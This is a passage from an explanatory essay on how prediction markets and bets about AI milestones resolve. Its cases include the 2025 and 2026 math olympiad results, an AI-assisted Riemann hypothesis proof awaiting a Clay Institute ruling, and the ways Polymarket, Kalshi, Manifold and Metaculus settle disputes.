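| Manifold, public access | An AI available to the public before the contest could get gold | No, on 29 July 2025 |
| Metaculus, open-source | An open-source AI earns gold | Unresolved, median August 2026 |
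| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a winner | 0.1¢ |

Another market, Polymarket's *Nothing ever happens AI edition*, suggests that the site did not regard the July results as a win. It covered 19 September to the end of 2025 and would resolve No if any of five things happened, including "AI wins IMO gold medal". There was no further olympiad in that period, so the only obvious way for that to happen was a declaration by one of the sources. Traders ended up paying 99.9 cents for a share that paid out if none of the five happened.

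### What the prices imply about *v*

Once nearly everyone accepts that AI has reached a milestone, *p* is close to 1 and the price of a Yes share is about *v*. The main Manifold market's 93% therefore implies a *v* of about 0.93. Polymarket's last trades imply 0.001, though by then those prices mostly reflected the fact that no declaration had come.

An estimate from before the contest would be more useful, because bettors still had to choose a market then. In the comments on the deadline market, a trader complained that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that those markets were probably about an open-source AI. If traders everywhere had the same *p*, and no market risked a mistaken Yes, the ratio of the prices equals the ratio of the verification probabilities, *v*. Taking Manifold's *v* as 0.93, *p* was 0.70 / 0.93, or 75%, and the real-money markets'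 *v* was 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40.

Metaculus provides a rough check. Shortly before the contest, forecasters on its question *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave 17% to a win in 2025. Their figures for all the years added up to 109%, so 16% is a fairer reading. The main Manifold market was then at 45%, which implies a *p* of 48% if *v* was 0.93. Dividing 16% by 48% gives about a one-in-three chance that the prize would be won in 2025 if some AI reached gold. Polymarket's *v* should have been at least one in three, because a declaration by the Grand Challenge would also have counted.

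Both estimates assume that different groups of people agreed about AI. If the real-money traders had thought gold only 50% likely, their price of 30 cents would imply a *v* of 0.6. They also had to lock up real money until December, which would push their price down slightly, while Manifold's traders risked only play money. Some people on Polymarket and Kalshi probably read only the title.

The eventual No doesn't prove that 0.40 was a bad estimate, since something with a 40% chance usually doesn't happen. The figure was an average over the systems that might win gold first. An openly shared AI that won gold would have had a good chance of satisfying one of the sources, but a private one had almost none. When two private systems won and no open one did, *v* fell to nearly zero. A bettor who had expected OpenAI or Google DeepMind to win gold first should have used a much lower *v* from the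 start.

### The same source a year later

Polymarket opened a 2026 version with the same two resolution sources, and in June Yes was trading at 82 cents. AI had already reached gold once, so *p* was perhaps 95%, and the price implied a *v* of 0.86. Yet the previous year's market, under identical rules, had ended with Yes at a tenth of a cent after two gold-medal scores.

The 82-cent price came from a tiny market, with 99 traders and about $6,000 traded in total. Many of the June trades were for less than $20, and one trader took the No side of most of them. Traders who read only the title could easily have set the price.

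AI then did even better than in 2025. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the Chinese company's model, dots-note-3.0, scored all 42 points. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia. RedNote described an official process in which companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a set period, and could not intervene while the AI worked. An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to four leading models and reported 42 points for each, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

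The price of Yes fell even though AI had passed the test with full marks. Orrery's *The market moved* showed it at 57 cents in late July, and by August Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* listed it at between 15 and 22 cents. Since *p* was practically 1, those prices are estimates of *v*. Someone who bought No shares at 18 cents in June held shares worth about 80 cents two months later.

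The market runs until 31 December 2026, so Yes could still win. RedNote has promised to make its model open-source "in the near future", but the Grand Challenge requires this before the contest begins. The model might qualify for the 2027 olympiad, which would be too late for this market. Yes could therefore win only if one of the sources declares a winner anyway, or if someone disputes the ruling and Polymarket's voters read the first sentence of the rules more generously.

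A market that named the olympiad's own graders as its source would have had a much higher *v*. The graders had marked Google DeepMind's proofs in 2025 and ran a process for AI companies in 2026. Polymarket's rules named two other organisations, and nobody changed the rules for the second year.

### A gold medal on an easy paper

Even people who won their bets may not have learned much about AI. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* distinguished results that might generate hype from results that would reveal something new. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) put the gold medals in the first group.

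The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the AIs solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. They did not solve the sixth, which was rated 50, a level Chen calls brutal. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. An AI that could solve any problem rated up to 26 would have got the same score as one that could solve any problem rated up to 49.

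Earlier results had covered the lower part of that range. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on a US contest. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad, though Google allowed it up to three days for some problems. Epoch AI also found the five solutions unremarkable. The models mostly took the obvious approach, and on the first problem they used paragraphs of algebra to reach a step that a person can see in a diagram.

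Christiano had anticipated this weakness. He thought an AI was more likely to get gold in a lucky year than to solve a really hard problem, and estimated that a more traditional theorem prover that was good at certain types of problem could win gold in 10–20% of years. His separate 4% forecast was for the hardest problem, which by his rules was the sixth in 2025, and no AI solved it that year. Yudkowsky therefore did better on the gold medal but could claim nothing on the hardest problem in 2025.

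Some readers thought Epoch AI undersold the result. The main market's 45% shows that many people were unsure an AI would win gold, and some had expected any gold to come from a specialised system like AlphaProof. One forecast quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost entirely because the exam problems might suit it. Instead, two language models won gold working in ordinary prose. This told people something new about how AI could reach gold, but a Yes share pays the same whichever system wins.

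Epoch AI does credit the models with a gain in reliability. Each model had one chance to submit an answer to each problem, and neither left a logical gap in its five proofs. Reliable reasoning matters in fields where people can recognise a good argument but no program can check it. The medal threshold measures reliability only indirectly, because one hard problem can obscure a gain and several easy ones can exaggerate it.

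Ana and Ben could bet on Chen's difficulty rating for the hardest problem that an AI solves. They would learn more from a rating of 25 or 45 than from the colour of a medal. But the ratings are one expert's judgement, and Chen would have to rate the next paper before Ana and Ben could settle the bet.

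## The Riemann hypothesis: proved, but not yet declared

An easy paper can make an olympiad medal uninformative, but the Riemann hypothesis was clearly hard, since mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has real part 1/2 (MathWorld, *Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

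Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. That is likely more than people had ever written in that language, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof-checking programs. These programs confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, so people mainly have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

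Testing and publication, which can delay a bet's resolution for years, therefore took only a day. Yet MathWorld's table of prize problems lists the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically "solved" but "active" at the Clay Mathematics Institute, and many bets depend on its status at the Institute.

### The two-year wait

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation, offered $1 million in 2000 for each of seven unsolved problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but did not call the problem solved. The institute said it looked forward to the struggle for a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, and that the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable". Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) quotes the institute's president,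 Martin Bridson, as saying of the prize, "We haven't decided".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the process, which the board approved in 2018:

1. A "qualifying outlet" publishes a complete solution. This normally means a refereed journal of worldwide repute.
2. At least two years pass, and the solution gains general acceptance among mathematicians. Clay may consider the articles, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise it.
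3. Clay decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, who report within "a reasonable time".
4. Clay decides whether to award the prize.

The computer check could speed up the first step. Clay may relax its conditions for a publication outlet if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. On the most generous reading, it could accept Alpöge's own release as the publication, and the two-year wait would then end on 20 November 2028. The committee starts work only after that, so it would have to report very quickly for Clay to make an award before the end of 2028.

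If a journal instead publishes a readable version in mid-2028, the two-year wait ends in mid-2030, and an award might follow in late 2030 or 2031. In the only precedent, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Clay announced the award in 2010. The same gap would put the Riemann prize in 2033 or 2034.

Clay can change its rules at its sole discretion, so even November 2028 is not a firm limit. But it has just praised an unhurried process, so it probably won't speed this one up.

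### A share in Clay's calendar

According to the terms reproduced in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, Kalshi's market pays if the Clay Mathematics Institute officially announces the award of a prize for any unsolved Millennium problem before a given date. A peer-reviewed paper is not enough without that announcement. The market still pays if the winner refuses the money, as Perelman did.

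Unless Clay changes its rules, the Riemann proof can't produce a Yes in the "before 2027" or "before 2028" contracts. A Yes before 2029 would require both the generous reading and the quick committee. The proof is most likely to produce a Yes in the contracts for 2030 and 2035.

Traders could have done similar arithmetic before there was any proof. Under Clay's rule, a prize awarded before 2030 needs a qualifying publication before 2028, and Solflare's pre-proof price for that contract was 38 cents. The contract for an award before 2028 was at 13 cents. Its price had reached 40 cents in February 2026 before dropping to 16, according to the automated market-analysis site Octagon AI. By that February, an award before 2028 already required a solution published in 2025 or earlier, and mathematicians had accepted none, so even 13 cents was a high price for the chance that Clay would waive its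 rule.

Now that *p* is 1 for the Riemann hypothesis, a contract on its prize alone would trade at *v*. Suppose Ana has no doubt about the proof. She gives a 20% chance to a journal publishing it in 2027, 40% to 2028 and 20% to 2029, and treats anything later as too late. She expects Clay to need a year after the two-year wait, and gives it an 85% chance of then making an award. A share in "before 2030" is worth nothing to her, because even a 2027 paper would lead to a prize in 2030. A share in "before 2035" is worth 0.8 × 0.85, or 68 cents, before any allowance for the years her money is tied up.

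An award might not be enough for a Yes ruling on Kalshi either. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another prize problem, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It claimed that smooth solutions can break down. Clay accepts an answer in either direction for this problem and has called it "apparently" settled. But Kalshi requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". Yes holders could reply that Clay's official problem description lists breakdown among the statements to prove, so OpenAI's result is a positive proof of one of them. Under this wording, Kalshi could still rule No even if Clay paid the $1 million prize, though that would be odd.

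Polymarket's version for 2025 was looser. The terms in Struct's *will a millennium prize problem be solved before the end of 2025* would have accepted an award or an announcement by Clay "otherwise" that one of the problems had been solved. If the deadline had been a year later, traders would now be arguing over whether Clay's 4 December statement counted. The better reading seems to be that it didn't, because Clay attributed the claim of a proof to Alpöge and said that the "required state" of understanding was still to come.

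### The same proof on Manifold

Manifold's markets on AI proofs of famous problems have many different resolution conditions, and one can resolve without waiting for a journal or for Clay. *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* requires "strong evidence" of a valid proof and uses the proof's public release date. If anyone else publishes a valid proof first, the market automatically resolves No. Traders had priced Yes at 3% before Alpöge's announcement, and the Lean check is enough evidence for the market's creator to resolve it No.

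Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* also dates a solution from the day somebody posts a valid proof. If the market's author accepts the Riemann proof as an AI's work, every deadline from the start of 2027 resolves Yes. A majority of mathematicians must first accept the proof, and the market stays open for disputes, but a slow ruling would only make traders wait longer and wouldn't change which years resolve Yes.

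Other authors require peer review:

| Market | Main conditions | Position after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first, before 2027 | Strong evidence that OpenAI was first | Can resolve No now |
| 129 conjectures | An AI finds a proof and most mathematicians accept it | Could resolve Yes without a journal |
| Human, AI or collaboration, by 2028 | A prestigious journal publishes a peer-reviewed proof | Must wait, and collaboration fits best |
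| Any prize problem, before 2032 | Peer review, with an AI credited as principal solver | Must wait, and credit is open to dispute |
| Any prize problem, before 2030 | Peer review, with no new mathematical insights from people | Needs a different proof, on a strict reading |
| Any prize problem, before 2035 | No human help with the solution | Needs a different proof |

The third of these, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, resolves N/A and refunds everyone if no verified proof appears in time. Its traders seem to have missed this rule. "No proof" was one of the answers, and it traded at 75% in a later copy of the market, even though anyone who held it until the end could only lose the stake or get it back. The other three answers should have added up to 100%, since one of them wins whenever the market isn't refunded. They added up to about 25%, with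 collaboration at 20%, an AI working mostly alone at 3% and people alone at 1.7%.

Dating rules can also produce odd results. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the year the "qualifying paper" first became public. Alpöge released code in 2026. If the paper that eventually passes peer review first appears in 2027, a literal reading of the rule would date the proof to 2027, even though anyone could download it in 2026.

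### Guidance or insight

Three of these markets depend on how much of the work was Alpöge's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes his part. Alpöge had been pursuing a combination of two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting. He writes that "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", after which Claude "began to leave me in awe". Among many other steps, Claude suggested the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, which was far longer than mathematicians would have expected.

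Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* allows people to prompt the model but not to add new mathematical insights. Choosing which two ideas to combine sounds like an insight. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* is stricter, and a comment on it says that a human "cannot provide any part of the solution". Neither market has to resolve No yet, because an AI might solve another prize problem alone before the deadline.

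Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* is harder to resolve because it requires that the AI "be credited as the principal solver, not merely as a tool". Someone who counts the steps each contributed would probably choose Claude, while someone who thinks finding the right approach matters more might choose Alpöge. Records of their months of work could show who had which ideas, but outsiders would need Alpöge or Anthropic to release them.

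The market's rules also don't specify who must give the credit. If a journal names only Alpöge as author, that may reflect its policy on AI authors more than Claude's share of the work. Clay's eligibility rules refer to a "person", so its citation would presumably name people too. A resolver who relied on the byline or the citation could rule No even if Claude had done nearly all the work.

A dispute over credit could delay Kalshi's market as well, although its terms don't mention AI. Clay looks closely at whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may include their author in the award. Alpöge's own timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. If Clay can't decide who deserves the credit, it may give no prize. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after another two years. An argument about authorship in 2030 could therefore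 make Yes holders miss the 2035 deadline even if nobody doubted the proof.

### What traders did after 20 November

Forecasters had not expected the proof so soon. Just before the announcement, Metaculus' forecast was around 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters leave old predictions in place, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. On Manifold, traders had put the chance of an AI program resolving the hypothesis before 2035 at 41.9%, according to the price-tracking site Coinrithm.

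The most striking jump afterwards was on a different problem, P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Kalshi's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. Traders were also paying 16 cents for a resolution before 2027, which he took to mean verification within 37 days.

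The way a P versus NP proof would be checked had not changed that week, so traders must have raised their estimate of what AI could prove. Such prices make sense only if a verified proof is enough to resolve the contract. A contract that required a Clay award by the same dates would have had almost no chance of paying out under the current rules, however good AI became.

### Half of a prize problem

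Solving the Yang–Mills problem requires a rigorous construction of a quantum theory of the kind physicists use for the strong nuclear force, and a proof that this theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction. A group led by the physicist David Gross examined the Lean version and reported in November that it met the standard mathematical requirements, known as the Wightman axioms. The mass gap remains unproved.

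This is worth nothing to a bettor so far. Clay considers only complete solutions, Kalshi excludes partial ones, and Manifold's market for 2030 requires a proof that "fully resolves" a problem. Clay's smaller award is for a counterexample that forces mathematicians to reformulate a problem, and under the rules it is not a Millennium Prize.

Ana and Ben could write a bet that pays 50 cents for the construction and 50 cents for the mass gap. Suppose that before October Ana gave the construction a 60% chance, and the mass gap a 20% chance once the construction existed. A share that paid $1 only for both was worth 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 cents. A share in the split bet was worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 36 cents. After OpenAI's result, the first share rose to 20 cents and the second to 60. With the split bet, Ana gets credit for being right about the construction, and readers learn more about progress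 from its price.

But somebody has to choose the weights in advance. Proving the mass gap may be much harder than constructing the theory, in which case 50 cents is too much for the construction. Splitting the problem also doesn't settle who solved it. If a person proves the mass gap for a theory that an AI constructed, a market on whether AI solved the whole problem would lead to the same argument as the one over Alpöge and Claude.

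### Why name an institution at all?

The Riemann proof would fill about 250,000 printed pages. No market author could referee it, and most could not referee a proof of ordinary length. Mowshowitz mentions a mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a separate 940-page manuscript on the same problem and says it is far from ready. If a market paid on any valid proof, its author would have to judge such a manuscript unless a computer had checked it. Under a declaration clause, the author only has to read an announcement. Clay's two years of scrutiny also make a mistaken Yes very unlikely, so *f* is close to zero.

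That makes bettors wait, and they can't do much to speed things up. Clay doesn't accept requests to recognise a solution, and it keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years. The institute is also waiting because it says its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and the Lean check establishes only correctness. Requiring both may be a good way to award a mathematics prize, but it makes a bet on whether AI can prove a theorem also depend on how quickly people can understand the proof.

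Some question writers named the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) without allowing for how it works. The market for 2030 accepts an "officially accepted CMI submission" as an alternative to a journal paper, but the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* says that it takes no direct submissions. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which had a deadline at the end of 2025, left the institute to judge whether any proof was valid. A participant guessed in the comments that recognition would take six months of peer review and another six of wider review, but the institute's rules require two years after publication alone.

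The delay comes more from the choice of institution than from the declaration clause. The Lean and Mathlib communities also made a declaration, and a contract that named them could have paid on 21 November. Naming them would have been a poor choice for the Poincaré conjecture, because Perelman wrote his proof in ordinary prose.

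## Who rules, and what happens when the wording fails

After an institution makes an announcement, somebody still has to decide whether it meets the terms of the bet. Who decides, how much effort goes into finding evidence, and how tempting it is to rule wrongly all depend on where people placed the bet.

| Resolver | Who usually finds the evidence | If nobody finds any | Who could gain from a wrong ruling |
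|---|---|---|---|
| The two bettors | Whoever claims to have won | No money moves | A loser who won't concede |
| A named panel | The side that needs a Yes, then the judges | Usually No | A side that has a friend among the judges |
| A question's author (Manifold) | Traders and the author | Usually No, sometimes a refund | The author, if he or she trades |
| Platform staff (Metaculus) | Staff and forecasters | Usually No | Contestants for a prize |
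| Exchange staff (Kalshi) | Staff | Usually No | Traders, and any staff who trade |
| Token holders (Polymarket) | Whoever proposes an outcome | Someone proposes No after the deadline | Voters who also hold shares |

### Bettors, panels and authors

Ana and Ben don't need a third person if they can agree. Ana finds the engineer's interview about the omelette and sends it to Ben, who either pays or explains why he won't. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded this way. Mistaken Yes rulings should be rare, because Ben has to accept that he lost. But *v* then depends on his honesty, and he can keep asking for better evidence until Ana gives up.

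A panel takes that power away from the loser. The bettors choose judges in advance, each side submits its evidence, and the judges vote. Judges like those in Marcus and Brundage's bet may look for more evidence, but unpaid judges have little reason to go far beyond what the bettors send them. The side that needs a Yes therefore still has to do most of the work of finding evidence.

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally rules on it. Traders post links and argue in the comments, and the author answers with clarifications before picking the outcome. Authors can trade in their own markets, though some promise not to. On Metaculus, staff make the rulings. They have no shares at stake, but in a contest their decisions can change who wins prize money.

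A platform can also end a question for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Manifold had a play-money version and a cash-prize version of a question about the best AI score on OSWorld, a test of how well AI uses a computer. When Manifold closed its cash-prize business, it resolved the cash-prize version as "partial" and left the play-money version open.

### Exchange staff

Kalshi's operations team checks each outcome against a source named in advance, such as an official statistic or a league result. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases, according to Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Traders don't have to find the evidence themselves, and they know who is responsible for a bad ruling, but they have to trust one company.

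Kalshi can settle a market without choosing Yes or No. Traders had bet on whether the singer Cardi B would perform in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She danced, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last prices before it had paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket had a contract on the same event, with more than $10 million in trades. The first ruling there was Yes, and somebody disputed it.

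Settling at the last price differs from a refund. If the last price were 26 cents, a trader who had paid 40 cents for a Yes share would lose 14 cents, and one who had paid 10 cents would gain 16. Settling this way also gives traders a reason to manipulate the price if they expect Kalshi to find the outcome ambiguous.

### Proposals, bonds and votes

Polymarket leaves most rulings to UMA, a cryptocurrency project that runs an "oracle", a system for feeding facts about the outside world into a blockchain. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

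1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. After a dispute, the process starts again with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, people submit evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of the UMA token then vote, which takes about another 48 hours.

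A proposer whose answer stands gets the $750 bond back plus a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond. If disputers catch every mistake, the reward is worth the risk only to someone who is at least 99.3% sure, since 750 / 755 = 0.993. That discourages careless proposals, but $5 won't pay for testing an AI, since the median cost of a single run of SWE-bench Verified is more than 30 times that. Someone who holds a lot of Yes shares may pay for a run, but a proposer working for the reward will look for a web page that already has the answer.

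Most proposals seem to come from a few specialists. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* found that in one large group of Polymarket markets, a single blockchain address made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November. Polymarket says anyone can propose, but the version of UMA's contract behind those markets can restrict proposals to an approved list.

The vote relies on a different incentive. Voters stake tokens, and the losing side forfeits some to the winners, so each voter tries to side with the majority. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that the truth is the most natural answer to converge on, and that token holders also want people to trust the system because their tokens lose value otherwise. Both arguments are weaker when the wording is unclear, because voters then need another way to guess what the majority will do.

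Voters often follow Polymarket's recommendation. In March 2025, holders of Yes shares were lobbying voters to rule that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee recommended No. According to Astral Codex Ten, that was too late to change the outcome, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to Yes, and Yes won with 99%. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that large holders can also sway a vote directly.

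Few questions get that far. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes up to the end of November 2025, a dispute rate of 1.0%. Of the 1,477 replacement requests, most of which followed a dispute, 253 (17%) drew another dispute, so a question disputed once is much more likely than average to be disputed again. Still, only one or two questions in a thousand reached a second dispute. The median time from there to settlement was roughly three to four days, which is short compared with the years an AI bet can run.

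Other dispute counts differ because they cover different periods and units. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that 558 of 140,582 events (0.4%) were disputed, while Kota puts UMA's dispute rate at about 1.5% of proposals. Mahrous' 0.31% comes from a much larger set of markets.

Reversals are rarer still. In the markets with the dominant proposer, the first proposal matched the final outcome in 99.8% to 99.9% of cases settled from September to November 2025. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the accuracy of the answers people give to UMA's oracle at 98.2%. Both figures are probably too optimistic for AI milestones, which are harder to check.

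### The letter or the purpose

Suppose the bet between Ana and Ben requires an unedited film of the robot cooking. The company publishes a film that cuts out the twenty minutes of mapping, but nobody doubts that the robot can cook. The bet resolves No if the resolver reads the wording strictly, and Yes if the resolver goes by the bet's purpose.

A trader who noticed the word "unedited" and bought No shares at 40 cents has a good case for the strict reading. She traded on the text that everyone could see, and a Yes would reward people who hadn't read it. But someone who looked up the price to learn about robots would have wanted the bet to resolve Yes. If traders put a 70% chance on a strict ruling, a Yes share costs 30 cents, even though everyone agrees on what the robot did.

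Strict reading doesn't always favour No. Kalshi had a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first number, so traders who had predicted the later, correct figure lost. Settling by the market's purpose would have paid the traders who were right about the audience, but it would have left everyone unsure when a published figure is final.

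Often the text doesn't have one strict reading. Traders exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. UMA's voters ruled No. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on peace with Iran was stuck in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent". Bets on AI milestones could lead to similar disputes, because "general intelligence" is at least as vague as "suit".

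Polymarket can add context to a question's rules after trading begins, as long as it doesn't change the question's basic intent. Question creators had published 1,549 such clarifications by the end of November 2025, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an outcome. Clarifications help voters, but they can hurt someone who bought shares based on a reasonable reading of the original text.

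A bet meant to measure AI progress seems best resolved by criteria that state this purpose, with the resolver using it only where the specific conditions are unclear. Traders can then price the specific conditions, and the resolver doesn't have to settle unforeseen cases by dictionary definitions. The edited film would still fail, because "unedited" is clear.

### Leaderboards and a cup of coffee

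Markets on which company has the best AI model tend to resolve by the exact wording of their terms. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the terms of one such contract. It pays on the company with the highest score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. The leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The contract specifies the style control setting, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. A model that wins votes with long, neatly formatted answers could lead only when the setting is off, so two traders who agree about which model is best can still bet on opposite outcomes.

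In one market on which company has the top AI model, a tie goes to the company whose name comes first alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. The rule has nothing to do with AI, but it lets the resolver settle the market. Ties are a problem when a market allows only one winner, as Polymarket's format did for the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared. A similar AI market for June, reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, also covers a missing source. If the leaderboard is offline, the resolver waits for it to return and uses another source if it never does.

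Kalshi's market on AI coding ability has a harsher rule. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), it pays on whichever company leads the LiveBench benchmark's coding table at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Kalshi will ignore any later revision, as it did with the Oscars. It offers contracts on nine companies, and if any other company leads, all nine pay nothing. In August a model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place. A panel of eight forecasters gave a 9.5% chance that an unlisted company would lead, so by their estimate a set of one Yes share in each of the nine companies was worth 90.5 cents.

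The OSWorld question shows that following a question's literal wording can misstate a result even when someone runs the test. A trader noted that OpenAI had reported a score of 42.9% for its Operator agent but had also said that the true score was much higher because of faults in the automatic grader. If a question asks for the best published score, the resolver should use 42.9%. If it is meant to track ability, the resolver has to estimate how many correct answers the grader rejected. Polymarket's 2025 olympiad market is the clearest large AI case of a question being resolved by its literal wording rather than its intent.

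Annulling a question can protect its purpose when neither a yes nor a no would mean much. In January 2025 Metaculus and the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a forecasting contest with a $10,000 prize pool. One question was whether US residents would be able to order Starbucks delivery before 2026 "using one of these major AI interfaces" (Metaculus, *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery*, 2025). It opened on 10 January, drew 1,298 forecasters and reached a forecast of 75%. Metaculus annulled it on 30 January.

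A week earlier, OpenAI had released Operator (OpenAI, *Computer-Using Agent*, 2025). That may explain why Metaculus annulled the question, though it may have had another reason. If Operator could order coffee through an ordinary website, a literal reader might say the answer was Yes, while someone who had pictured a chatbot with a built-in ordering service might say that nothing relevant had happened. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called the question a favourite and blamed the annulment on missing "carve-outs and caveats".

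On the Baseline score, a 75% forecast would have scored +58 after a Yes and −100 after a No. The annulment cancelled these scores, even for anyone who had foreseen Operator. But the rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) gave contestants until the end of 31 January to change the forecasts that counted for prizes, so they could still move their effort to other questions when Metaculus annulled this one. Annulling it in December, once most people knew who was winning, would have been much harder to defend.

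Metaculus annulled another question, probably because an assumption behind it had failed. On 21 November 2023, RyanBeck (2023) asked when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would release an AI model or a new feature for one. Microsoft had just said it was hiring the two men after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days both were back at OpenAI, and Metaculus annulled the question on 29 November. Read literally, the question could have been resolved by OpenAI's next release, but forecasters would have learned nothing from that about the new team at Microsoft.

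### Paying out a probability

Some forecasters have proposed a standing "resolution council" for AI questions that can't be settled with published figures. The council would give its best estimate of quantities such as how much computing the largest training run used, or the year by which AI generates the designs behind at least 15% of US patents. Its members, or researchers working for them, would be responsible for finding evidence. If no one published the answer, the question would resolve to that estimate instead of defaulting to No.

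A single resolver can do something similar. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve Yes if an AI beat the community's forecasts. Otherwise, unless a negative result appeared in the last quarter of 2025, it would resolve to its creator's "subjective credence" that one engineer could have built such a system in four months from AI that already existed. The creator promised not to trade, which matters more than usual because the payout could depend on the creator's own opinion.

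Ana's robot bet shows why this rule is attractive. On her figures, there is a 30.8% chance that the resolver accepts a report, and a 69.2% chance that he doesn't. In the second case, she thinks there is a 43.4% chance that the robot exists. Suppose the resolver has the same beliefs and pays that probability instead of ruling No. A Yes share is then worth

0.308 × $1 + 0.692 × $0.434 = 60.8 cents

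That is almost exactly her 60% belief in the robot, and the extra 0.8 cents comes from staged videos. Paying out a well-judged probability removes nearly all the distortion caused by missing evidence, and nobody has to run a test.

However, the resolver may not share her beliefs. If he would put the robot's chance at 20% after hearing nothing, her share is worth 44.6 cents. A council can average out one person's quirks, but its members may all have the same bias. The people who proposed the councils conceded that on questions such as the risk of extinction from a much larger training run, a council might know no more than the forecasters, who would then mostly be predicting the council's opinion. Paying out probabilities therefore works best for milestones close to something people have already tested.

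### Language models as resolvers

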